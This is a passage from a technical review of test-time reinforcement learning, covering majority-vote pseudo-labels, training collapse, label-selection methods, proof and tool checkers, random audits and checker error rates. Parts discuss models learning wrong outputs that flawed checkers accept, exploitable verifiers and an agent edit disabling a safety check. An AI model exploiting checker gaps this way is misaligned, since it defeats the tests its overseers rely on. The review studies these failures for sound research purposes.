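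Stronger regularisation slows the process without changing where it ends. At $b = 10$, ten rounds have the same effect as one round at $b = 1$, because each round's penalty measures the distance from the previous round's model. If it measured the distance from the original model, the wrong answer in the example would stop at 0.64.

He and colleagues prove that the majority's share approaches 1, assuming that the same answer wins the vote in every round and that each update increases its share. The figures in the table also assume that each round reaches the best possible solution. Real training takes one gradient step per round and moves only part of the way toward that solution, so the shares change more slowly.

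The assumption of a stable winner is doubtful when the vote is close. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that on some questions the pseudo-label may change if the model samples again. In the example above, the correct answer would win a 64-sample vote about 30% of the time if the other answers are scattered. Chance in the first few votes can then influence which answer training later strengthens.

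### Rise, then fall

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once rewarding answers that matched the model's own majority vote and once rewarding answers that matched an answer key. At first, training on votes produced equal or better accuracy on three competition benchmarks. Accuracy then fell, while the reward for agreeing with the vote kept rising.

Performance also rose and then fell with four other rewards based on the model's own confidence. With self-certainty, which rewards next-word probabilities that are far from uniform, performance declined about as slowly as with voting. Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced very short answers, since every extra word lowers that probability. Two rewards for low entropy, or low uncertainty about the next word, produced repetitive text, which is easy to predict.

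Changing the batch size, sampling temperature, regularisation and number of responses affected when performance declined, but it declined under nearly every setting. The most stable combination collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data. Gupta and Joshi describe similar failures elsewhere, including one in which the accuracy of the model's responses fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose.

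How long majority-vote rewards stay accurate depends heavily on the starting model. Almost none of the rewards were correct by step 40 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. For a Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on worked reasoning, more than 80% stayed correct throughout. He et al. propose using the step at which collapse occurs to predict how much a model would gain from training with an answer key. Across seven models, this test took 5.6 times fewer tokens than running that training. They describe the test as label-free, but it needs the correct answers to check whether the rewards match the true ones.

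The model was also trained on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for low entropy instead of agreement with a vote. On 22 of them, it only became more confident in the answer it already preferred. On two it switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and on one it switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

### What an average can hide

A model's overall score can rise while it gets worse at particular problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each problem through training. In pooled results from three models on MATH-500 and the 2025 AIME, the models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably, got worse at another 21.6%, and newly learned only 0.7%. Overall accuracy could still rise because the models became more consistent on problems they had often solved before.

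The ratio of 31 degraded problems to each learned one depends partly on the definitions. A problem counts as degraded if its accuracy starts at 50% or more and falls by over 20 points. It counts as learned only if its accuracy starts below 15% and reaches at least 50%. A problem that rises from 30% to 90% therefore doesn't count as learned, even though one that falls from 55% to 30% counts as degraded.

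One model also produced most of the losses.

| Model, on MATH-500 | Degraded | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% |

These percentages imply that the Llama model accounts for nearly four-fifths of all degraded problems, and its results are hard to reconcile. Accuracy on its degraded problems fell by 63 points on average. Combined with the results for the other categories, that would put its final accuracy at no more than about 45%, yet Lin and colleagues report that it rose from 43.9% to 52.1% after training. The figures may come from different checkpoints or sampling settings. Without this model, the pooled share of degraded problems is about 7%, still several times the share learned.

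Correct answers tend to be lost early in training. On MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of the Llama model's samples while the winning answer was still changing often, but in 3.3% after the votes had settled. Lin and colleagues call the early period the "correct-answer extinction window" because a correct answer seldom returned once a wrong one had taken over.

The proposed remedy, TTRL-Guard, uses no outside answers. It reduces the reward on questions where the most common answer keeps changing and gives a small reward to any runner-up with enough votes. It also skips many updates on questions where one answer has come to dominate after earlier competing with others. For the Llama model on MATH-500, it cut the share of problems on which performance declined, including milder declines, from 60.2% to 28.0%. The share of problems the model newly learned to solve rose only from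 0.2% to 0.8%, so the method mainly protected what the model could already do.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes another method meant to make the vote safer, which sets a strict standard for accepting a majority answer and uses negative labels to rule out unlikely ones. However, *MS-TTRL* (2026) notes that most such methods still rely on how often an answer appears. When the model's most common answer is wrong, a correction has to come from other questions or from outside the model.

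### Why training on wrong votes can still help

Sharpening each question separately doesn't explain some of He and colleagues' own results. In runs of 600 steps, training collapsed with 512 or more problems but stayed stable with 32 or 128. They then trained a model on 32 problems for which a wrong answer had received more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was correct and the model had become surer of its wrong answers, yet its accuracy on two competition benchmarks had improved.

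He et al. suspect that training on a small set of problems teaches the model isolated answers without changing its general approach. When trained on 32 problems, the model moved about half as far from its starting point as when trained on 512. This could explain why benchmark scores didn't fall, but it doesn't explain why they rose.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, propose an explanation. For each question, training computes a gradient, the direction in which that question's rewards would move the weights. It then adds the gradients for a batch and applies the sum to the weights, which all the questions share. In their measurements with batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. One wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question, but wrong labels do serious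 damage when many of them push the weights in the same direction.

To make this precise, Wilson and colleagues split the update from voting into two parts:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1 - s)\,G_{\text{key}} + E$$

Here $G_{\text{key}}$ is the update that an answer key would have produced on the same responses. The number $s$ is the shrinkage, which acts roughly like a lower learning rate. The remainder $E$, at right angles to $G_{\text{key}}$, is the misdirection.

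Errors with unrelated directions partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of their number. Gradients with a common direction add up almost in proportion to their number, so in a large batch they outweigh the errors. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the $B$ questions in a batch have wrong labels, and the errors are about as large as the correct gradients, the size of $E$ relative to $G_{\text{key}}$ is

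$$R = \sqrt{\varepsilon\,\frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B - 1)\rho_g}}$$

where $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ are the average alignment between pairs of errors and between pairs of correct gradients. The table shows $R$ when 60% of the labels are wrong and $\rho_g$ is 0.02, close to a value that they measured.

| Questions in the batch | Unrelated errors ($\rho_e = 0$) | Errors that share a direction ($\rho_e = 0.02$) |
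|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 256 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 2,560 | 0.11 | 0.60 |

In a large enough batch, unrelated errors nearly cancel out, even though most labels are wrong. Errors that point in the same direction leave a misdirection of about 0.6 at any batch size.

To find out which case applies to voting, Wilson and colleagues stored compressed gradients for every response, which let them compute the update each reward would produce on the same responses. They compared updates by cosine, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For Qwen3-4B-Base, answer-key updates from two separate halves of the questions had a cosine of only 0.61, because much of each gradient is specific to its question. A voting update from one half and an answer-key update from the other had nearly the same cosine, 0.60. Once they corrected for this sampling noise, the estimated cosine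 between voting and answer-key updates was within the margin of error of 1 for all five models.

Deliberately corrupted rewards support the explanation. The following results are for Qwen3-1.7B-Base; sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Corrected cosine with the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Answer key with random errors | 20.4% | 1.011 |
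| Answer key with errors chosen by response length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Answer key with more errors chosen by response length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

The length rule marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. That gave every question the same bias, and at the higher error rate the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on its own majority votes, using 256 questions per step, and tested it on the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, almost none of which appeared in the training data. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66 (19.7%), whereas sampling again would have changed about 7% by chance. Only 3 of the 68 majority answers that were originally correct became wrong. The improvement must have come from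 training on other problems.

However, training on the majority vote did not match training on the answer key over the whole run. The table compares the MATH-500 results of the original model with those of both runs after 20 steps.

| Change in accuracy, percentage points | Trained on votes | Trained with the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers | +23.7 | +26.2 |
| Majority of 64 answers | +2.6 | +9.9 |

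Training on votes achieved most of the gain in the accuracy of single answers but only about a quarter of the gain in the accuracy of majority answers. It mainly taught the model to give on its first attempt the answer it would otherwise have reached by voting. In a separate test on the hardest problems, doubling the batch size to 512 did not close the gap.

The comparison of gradients left out questions on which the responses were all right or all wrong, because an answer key gives no update there, although votes often still do. This removed 92 of the 256 questions in one batch. Including them left the corrected cosine near 1, at 0.985, but raised the misdirection in that batch from 0.43 to 0.75, so the batch contained a fair amount of movement that an answer key would not have caused.

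### Where the two explanations agree and differ

Under both explanations, training a model on its majority vote for a single question in isolation strengthens its most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Wilson and colleagues don't dispute that the process can collapse. Their training run also looks a lot like sharpening, since the majority answers improved so little.

Wilson and colleagues disagree with He and colleagues about what determines success when a model trains on many questions together. He and colleagues say it depends on whether the model's confidence tends to match correctness. Wilson and colleagues say that even frequent, confident errors can be harmless if they are unrelated, while a small error shared across many questions can do harm. Such shared errors would include common misconceptions and a learned preference for short or repetitive answers, which applies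 to every question. Three of He and colleagues' five rewards failed because of such a preference.

Batch size may account for some of the conflicting evidence. Lin and colleagues trained on 8 questions at a time. Wilson and colleagues examined the Llama model that lost the most problems in that study. They found that a question's own gradient caused about 30% of the change in its output in a batch of 8, and less than 1% in a batch of 64. With small batches, a wrong vote can directly worsen the model's answer to the question it came from. Repeating the experiment with larger batches would test how much of the loss this explains.

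The runs also differ greatly in length. Wilson and colleagues trained for 26 steps, while He and colleagues saw their most stable setting collapse after about 1,000. Even over nine steps, the voting errors were slightly aligned from one step to the next, with an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the answer key, so they accumulated a little faster than unrelated errors would. Such weak alignment could matter in a long run even if it doesn't in a short one. Neither group tracked the alignment of errors through a collapse, which would be the most direct test of the batch explanation.

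The findings on dataset size are harder to reconcile. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied questions because errors can build up when a model trains repeatedly on the same ones. But in He and colleagues' experiments, training collapsed on the large datasets and not on the small ones, even though the model saw each of 32 problems hundreds of times. Errors did build up on those problems, as Wilson and colleagues would expect, but they did not spread to the benchmarks. Wilson and colleagues' theory does not yet explain why training on a large and varied set should fail.

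Full training runs with wrong labels also suggest that errors don't cancel completely. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, which took its wrong labels from the model's own mistakes, accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. That study used fixed reference answers, though, while voting replaces its labels as the model changes. Wilson and colleagues found that replacing the labels matters. At step 20, labels from the original model were almost as accurate as new votes but produced only 63% of the update that the answer key would have produced, compared with 98% for the new votes.

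On present evidence, short training runs on majority votes are defensible for subjects where answers are easy to compare and the model's mistakes vary. Large batches and new votes each round should help. The voting reward can't be used to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising as accuracy falls. Even in Wilson and colleagues' short run, the gap between the voting reward and true accuracy grew from 9 to 15 points, while it stayed at 9 to 10 points in the run with the answer key. Measuring that gap requires correct answers to at least a sample of the questions.

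## Which cases should be sent for an outside answer, and how many are enough?

A developer who can pay for correct answers to only a fifth of the training questions has to choose which fifth. It may be better to choose questions where a correct answer would most change what the model learns than questions where the model seems unsure, because choosing by uncertainty skips those the model gets confidently wrong. The developer also needs a rule for handling the other four-fifths, and in the main experiment on this problem, that rule mattered about as much as the choice of questions.

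### How much a correct answer would change

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, value a label by the difference it makes to the advantages, the numbers that tell training which responses to encourage. Suppose the model answers a question $G$ times. Let $A$ be the list of advantages that the correct label would produce, and $\tilde{A}$ the list that the majority vote produces. The score is the distance between the two lists:

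$$s = \lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{G} (A_i - \tilde{A}_i)^2}$$

In the earlier example, a coding agent predicted a function's output eight times. It answered 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once, and 15 was correct. Replacing the vote with the correct label changes the advantage of each 12 by 1.35, of each 15 by 3.02, and of the 9 by 0.71. The score is therefore $\sqrt{5(1.35)^2 + 2(3.02)^2 + (0.71)^2}$, or about 5.3.

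When the majority is correct, the two lists are the same and the score is zero. When the majority is wrong and none of the eight answers is correct, no answer is rewarded under the correct label, so all the advantages under that label are zero and the score is $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8. The label then cancels a bad update but can't move the model toward a better answer.

The table compares the score with entropy, a common measure of uncertainty that is low when most answers match.

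| Eight answers to one question | Entropy, bits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 matching wrong answers, 1 correct | 0.54 | 5.7 |
| 5 matching wrong answers, 2 correct, 1 other | 1.30 | 5.3 |
| 2 matching wrong answers, 1 correct, 5 others that all differ | 2.75 | 4.4 |
| 5 matching wrong answers, 3 others that all differ, none correct | 1.55 | 2.8 |
| 8 matching wrong answers | 0 | 0 |

An outside label is most useful in the first row, where the vote would reward seven copies of a wrong answer and suppress the only correct one. Selecting the most uncertain questions first would put the third row at the top of the list and the first row near the end. High entropy also doesn't show whether the model's minority answers include a correct one.

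The last row shows a limitation of the score. When all eight answers match, neither reward changes the weights, so a label would have no effect on that training step and a score of zero makes sense. But for someone deciding whether to believe the answer, a unanimous error is the most dangerous case in the table.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a high score limits how well the vote's update can align with the correct one. In the simplest case, where the responses affect the weights equally and independently, the cosine between the two updates is $1 - s^2/2G$. For the function example this is −0.75, so the vote's update moves the weights largely in the wrong direction. The guarantee weakens quickly when the responses affect the weights unevenly. It also covers only one question at a time, so it can't show whether errors on different questions cancel out. Wilson and colleagues consider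 that question decisive in large batches.

### Keep, ask or drop

Calculating the score requires the correct answer, so a developer can't use the score itself to decide which questions to send for an outside answer. Wang and colleagues instead predict the score with two small neural networks trained alongside the model. The networks' inputs include the model's internal state after reading the question and after each response, the lengths of the responses, and how the votes split. This method, active label selection, handles each batch in four steps.

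1. The first classifier estimates the probability that the majority answer is correct. The method keeps the questions with the highest estimates and trains on their votes, scaling down each update according to the estimate.
2. For the remaining questions, the second classifier assumes that the majority is wrong and predicts how many of the other responses are correct. That number and the size of the majority determine the score, so the prediction gives an expected score.
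3. The questions with the highest expected scores go out for a label, up to the budget.
4. The method drops all other questions from that update.

For the two larger Qwen models, Wang and colleagues used the vote to select a quarter of the mathematics questions to keep. With a 20% label budget, the method therefore dropped at least 55% of them.

### Results with a fifth of the labels

The training set had 17,398 mathematics problems, so a 20% budget covered about 3,480 labels in each of two passes. The dataset already contained the answers, so the experiment only simulated buying them. The table gives average percent accuracy on six other sets of mathematics problems. The random and uncertainty-based methods also bought labels for 20% of the questions but used the majority vote for all the others.

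| Model | Votes only | Random 20% | Most uncertain 20% | Active label selection, 20% | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.2 | 22.9 | 22.5 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.0 | 32.2 | 31.5 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.5 | 35.5 | 36.9 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 26.3 | 26.2 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Actively selecting which cases to label closed 55% to 100% of the gap between voting and full labelling. Labelling randomly chosen cases closed almost none of it, so thousands of correct answers barely helped when the wrong votes stayed in the training data.

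Better selection accounts for only part of the gain. Wang and colleagues also tested a method that used the true scores, which no real developer would have, to pick the best 20% of questions to label. It kept the vote on the other 80%, even where it was wrong. On the 8B model, this method reached 39.5%, about four points above random selection but four points below active label selection, which had to guess the scores. Since the guesses can't be better than the true scores, the remaining advantage must come from how active label selection treats unlabelled questions, which it mostly drops.

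Other tests support the same conclusion. The random and uncertainty-based methods did better when they discarded all votes and trained only on the labels they had requested. Active label selection still beat most of these label-only versions, and its accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues removed the votes it had classified as reliable. Reliable votes are therefore worth keeping if the developer can identify them.

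The choice of questions also matters, because correcting wrong majority votes is evidently not enough if the most damaging ones are missed. In a preliminary experiment, every selection method chose only from questions whose majority answer was wrong. Training still collapsed when questions were chosen at random or by uncertainty, while choosing them by the true score largely prevented collapse.

The differences were larger on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Qwen3-8B solved 12.4% of them before training and 9.4% after training on votes. It solved 10.5% with labels for randomly chosen questions, 29.8% with labels for the most uncertain questions, 91.0% with active label selection, and 92.7% with full labelling. On the 4B model, labelling the most uncertain questions did worse than labelling random ones (12.8% against 29.6%), so neither method was consistently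 better.

These results come from models of at most 8 billion parameters on subjects with short, definite answers. Wang and colleagues also define success by a run's best checkpoint, and finding that checkpoint requires a labelled test set on top of the 20% budget.

### Proofs for the majority answer

If a machine can supply the outside answer, every question can have one. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has a model answer each question eight times and uses a proof to decide whether to reward the most common answer. One language model translates the question and that answer into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and another compares the translation with the original. A third model then makes up to 16 attempts at a proof. If Lean accepts one, training rewards the responses that gave that answer.

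The pipeline makes mistakes, mainly in translation. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were correct, and it accepted 88.0% of the correct ones. At the start of training, Qwen2.5-7B's majority answer was wrong on 49.1% of the questions, and plain voting would have used all of those answers as labels. If the pipeline's accuracy was the same at that point, requiring a proof cut the wrong labels to about 8% of all questions.

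A failed proof can mean that the answer is wrong or just that it is hard to prove. Chen, Fu and colleagues therefore use a fallback reward that slightly penalises the majority answer and in effect holds a second vote among the other answers, favouring the most popular. In the function example, GRPO would turn this reward into an advantage of +1.20 for each 15, −2.26 for the 9 and −0.03 for each 12.

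The fallback can also do harm. If the three minority answers all differ, only the small penalty on the majority remains, and GRPO's rescaling enlarges it to a full-sized update. Each majority response then gets an advantage of −0.77 and each of the others +1.29. When the majority answer is correct but unproved, this update encourages three wrong answers. The figures above imply that about 6% of questions have a correct but unproved majority answer at the start.

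On average, the method still worked about as well as an answer key. The table shows mean percent accuracy on nine benchmarks after training on 7,500 mathematics problems.

| Model | Votes only | Proof, no reward if unproved | Proof with fallback reward | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6 | 33.5 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.9 | 30.6 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 43.2 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

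The fallback reward added between 0.7 and 1.9 points over giving no reward, but another result in the study casts doubt on differences that small. One variant rewarded the majority answer whether or not the proof succeeded. By the published formula, this is identical to plain voting, yet it scored 4.4 and 7.3 points lower than plain voting on the two Qwen models. Unless the runs differed in some way the study doesn't describe, scores from training on votes vary between runs by more than the fallback added.

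Checking the second and third most common answers as well brought no improvement. In 78–85% of the cases where the majority was wrong, none of the eight responses was right, so further proofs could not have identified a correct one. A correct minority answer lost to a wrong majority on only 5–9% of all questions, and Wang and colleagues' score is highest on these. If such questions are equally rare in other training sets, a 20% label budget is large enough to label all of them, and the difficulty is finding them.

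Proof checking added about 200 seconds to a 100-second training step at first, and less later, because the system stored and reused its verdicts.

### Weak checks as extra votes

Few subjects have a checker as accurate as this one. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) used a much weaker checker that influences the vote but doesn't decide it. For each of 64 responses, a small coding model writes a short program that redoes the calculation. An interpreter runs the program, and the response passes if its answer matches the program's. In the best setting, a response that passes gets five votes and any other response gets one. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label for training.

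Only 25–39% of the responses that passed were correct. The check can still help a vote, because the published accuracy figures imply that a correct response was 2.1 to 2.5 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a correct response counted for about 3.1 votes on average and a wrong one for about 1.8, so a correct answer could win with roughly 60% as many responses as a competing wrong answer.

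The weighted vote beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of five models and three mathematics benchmarks, by 0.6 to 5.0 points, though many of these gains were smaller than the variation between runs. The extra votes changed the winning answer on only 5% of AIME questions and 13% of MATH-500 questions.

Counting only the responses that passed was less reliable. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this hard filter discards nearly half of the correct responses. When the checker's mistakes favour one wrong answer, the filter also removes votes that could have outvoted that answer. A hard filter suits a checker that rarely accepts wrong answers, like the Lean pipeline, while a weak checker is safer as a source of extra votes. With a very weak checker, a coding model of half a billion parameters, the labels became less stable than under plain voting.

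Running the checking programs contributed about half of the largest gain. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.8% on the 2024 AIME after training on plain votes, 18.3% when the separate coding model judged responses without running anything, and 20.8% when the coding model ran its programs. When Qwen wrote its own checking programs, it reached only 16.7%. Two other models gained almost as much from checking themselves as from the separate coding model, so the benefit of a second model varies.

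Liao and colleagues also tried letting the model use the interpreter while answering questions, then taking a vote over the results. This did worse than voting without the tool. The interpreter helped only when it checked answers the model had already given.

### How small can the outside share be?

At the lower extreme, a system might get one outside check and otherwise rely on its own criticism. *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested this with 144 sequences in which GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku or Gemini 2.0 Flash revised an answer ten times. Half of the sequences included one calculation or factual check at the third revision. In the unchecked sequences, the amount of text changed per revision fell by 55%, and accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly. The amount changed rose by 28% between the second and fourth revisions when the check was included.

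The rebound is weak evidence that one check is enough. It measures how much the text changed, and any new material in the prompt would probably cause some rewriting, whether or not the answer improved. The models were also small and are now old. The result without a check is better supported because it agrees with other work. In their survey of self-improvement, Chen and colleagues describe an influential finding that language models largely can't correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and they report that nearly all the newer systems they cover use an external signal.

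When a model trains on its own votes, the timing of a check also matters. The sharpening formula from He and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much. In the earlier example with $b = 1$, a wrong answer started with a 0.40 share of the responses and the correct one with 0.35. A single correct label in the first round would raise the correct answer's share to 0.59. The correct answer would then win the vote, and later rounds of voting would strengthen it without further labels.

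After three rounds of voting, the wrong answer has a share of 0.93 and the correct one 0.04. It now takes four labels in a row to put the correct answer ahead, and only if that answer appears among the responses, since training can't reward an answer the model didn't give. At a share of 0.04, there is a 72% chance that none of eight responses is correct. This calculation ignores the influence of other questions, but it is consistent with Lin and colleagues' finding that correct answers disappear early and rarely return. More labels should therefore be used at the start than in later rounds.

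Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, ask whether the outside share can shrink towards zero. In their simplest model, each generation learns from a mixture of outside data, with share $\alpha_t$, and the previous generation's output. The fraction of the original error left after $t$ rounds is

$$\beta_t = (1-\alpha_0)(1-\alpha_1)\cdots(1-\alpha_{t-1})$$

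If no single share equals 1, this fraction goes to zero exactly when the running total of the shares grows without limit.

| Outside share in round $t$ | Error left after 10 rounds | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in every round | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| $1/(t+2)$ | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| $1/(t+2)^2$ | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% |

Both shrinking shares approach zero, but only $1/(t+2)$ removes the error, while the faster decline permanently leaves half of it. So this model has no fixed minimum share of outside evidence, but the share must not shrink too quickly.

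The model underestimates how much outside data a loop that trains on votes needs. It assumes that each generation copies the last without favoring any answer, but voting strengthens whichever answer is ahead, so outside data must overcome an error that grows between corrections. Gupta and Joshi report a comparable case with an exploitable checker, in which consulting a trusted check every ten steps only slowed the damage, and preventing collapse required consulting it every two steps.

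Zenil and colleagues also warn against treating the share of outside data as the only measure of outside influence. A chess program can generate all of its own games and still improve, because the rules determine who won. Similarly, a loop with a proof checker may use no human answers but still submit every question to an outside check.

Nobody has established a minimum share of labelled cases that holds across systems. In the most direct test, Wang and colleagues varied the label budget for Qwen3-1.7B and found that active label selection matched full labelling with 40% of the labels. That test covered one small model in one subject. Their other results suggest that a developer who can't identify the harmful votes would need far more labels or would have to discard the votes.

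### Random audits

A routing rule needs outside answers to cases it did not send out, because only those answers can show which cases it wrongly kept. In active label selection, both classifiers train only on questions for which the method obtained a label. After a warm-up period, it gets labels only for questions that the first classifier marks as unreliable. If that classifier wrongly marks some kind of vote as reliable, the method keeps those votes without getting labels that would reveal the mistake.

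Early examples give limited protection because the system stores at most 2,048 examples for each classifier. At about 13 labels per step, new examples would replace the whole store in around 160 of the run's roughly 540 steps, while the model and its errors continue to change. Self-consistent errors, which Tan and colleagues found hard to detect, are also most likely to end up among the trusted questions.

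A random audit would fill this gap. After the model has answered, the developer picks some of the trusted cases at random and obtains correct answers for them. If 300 randomly chosen cases contain no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate among all such cases is below about 1%. The larger Qwen runs kept about 8,700 votes over two passes and obtained up to about 6,960 labels, so an audit of 300 cases would have needed about 4% as many labels.

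Such an audit measures how often the rule is wrong, and a few hundred labels can do that even if they are too few to teach the model much. They would also show whether accuracy is falling while agreement rises, which the voting reward can't measure. Wang and colleagues found that random labels barely improved the model, but they were testing labels for training and did not test an audit.

The closest tested example that Gupta and Joshi describe is a method that sends about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a second verifier. It uses the results to estimate how often the checker rejects correct answers and adjusts training accordingly. When the checker's mistakes depended on the format of the answer, this raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. The method samples only rejections, so it can't find wrong answers that the checker accepts.

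An audit should therefore cover every outcome of the routing rule. For the coding agent, an engineer would examine a random sample of the edits that the agent approved by itself and a smaller sample of those it discarded. Sampling also has to continue throughout the run, because 300 clean results from the first week are weak evidence about a model that has since changed. If 5% of the trusted cases were wrong, checking a random 60 of them in each period would give the developer about a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

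Random audits often miss rare errors. If one edit in 10,000 disables a safety check, an audit would need about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of catching one. Every edit that could do such damage should go to an outside check, no matter how confident the agent is or how well its other decisions have done in audits.

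## How do executable tests and proof checkers go wrong?

A test suite can pass a faulty patch, and an answer-matching program can reject a correct answer because of a stray full stop. When a checker supplies the training reward, its error rate matters less than whether the model can learn to produce wrong outputs that the checker accepts.

### What each checker leaves unchecked

A test suite runs the patched program on inputs chosen in advance and compares the results with the expected ones, so it checks the program only on those inputs. A function that crashes on an empty file will pass if no test uses one.

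An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. The comparison may require identical text, allow a small numerical difference, or use algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal. The checker ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess passes. It also can't detect a mistake in the reference answer.

A proof checker such as Lean confirms that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. The result is close to certain, but it applies only to the formal statement, which may not match what its author meant. In the earlier example, the proof showed that a patched sorting routine always returns a sorted list. A routine that throws away its input and returns an empty list satisfies the same statement, because an empty list is sorted. The statement should also have required the output to contain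 the same items as the input.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for such gaps in five widely used collections of Lean problems. Their automatic checks covered about 10,000 problems across 13 versions of the collections and raised 4,833 warnings. Of these, 398 came with mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample to the statement. The other warnings include false alarms, and some problems appear in several versions, so the total can't be read as an error rate.

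Some of the defects come from Lean's conventions. In its natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0 and dividing by zero gives 0, so a literal translation of a textbook formula can change its meaning. One problem described a smallest period with conditions that nothing could satisfy. Any conclusion can be proved from contradictory assumptions, so a model could solve that problem without doing the mathematics.

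The software around the proof checker can fail too. In older versions of Lean, a bug let one proof-search command report success when the kernel, the core program that checks proofs, had not verified a finished theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three published proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed.

### Two error rates and J

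The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that a checker passes. The false-rejection rate is the share of right outputs that it refuses. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine them in one number, which statisticians call Youden's index:

$$J = 1 - \text{false-acceptance rate} - \text{false-rejection rate}$$

Suppose the coding agent's test suite passes 30% of wrong patches and rejects 10% of right ones. A right patch then receives an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.3. The gap between them is $J = 1 - 0.3 - 0.1 = 0.6$, compared with 1 under a perfect checker. GRPO can learn from this gap because it compares each patch with the average of its group.

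The developer can't work out from $J$ alone what share of the passing patches are correct, because that also depends on how often the agent writes correct ones. If only 10% of its patches are correct, the suite passes 9 correct patches and 27 wrong ones out of every 100 the agent writes, so three-quarters of the rewards go to wrong patches. But a correct patch is still three times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so training should favor correct patches.

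Rad and colleagues describe how the probability $p$ of a wrong answer to a question changes during training. In the simplest version,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ sets the direction. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, training has no systematic effect, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. A positive $J$ below 1 mainly slows learning, by a factor of roughly $1/J$. With $J = 0.6$, training would need about 1.7 times as many steps as with a perfect checker.

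In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python tasks and flipped the checker's verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of the validation tasks before training.

| False acceptances | False rejections | $J$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
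| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |

The order matches the prediction, but the runs ended after 1,410 steps, so they don't show whether training with a noisy checker would eventually catch up.

The two rows with $J = 0.3$ suggest that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. The equation gives a possible reason. When a model is wrong 87% of the time, a checker that rejects all wrong answers and most right ones seldom gives a reward, so $\sigma$ is about 0.19. For the checker that accepts 70% of wrong answers, $\sigma$ is about 0.44. The update is divided by $\sigma$, so the first checker produces a larger update. By the same equation, the second checker should have the advantage once the model is right more than half the time.

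Models also differ in how much random reward error they tolerate. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts only slower learning.

### How often real checkers are wrong

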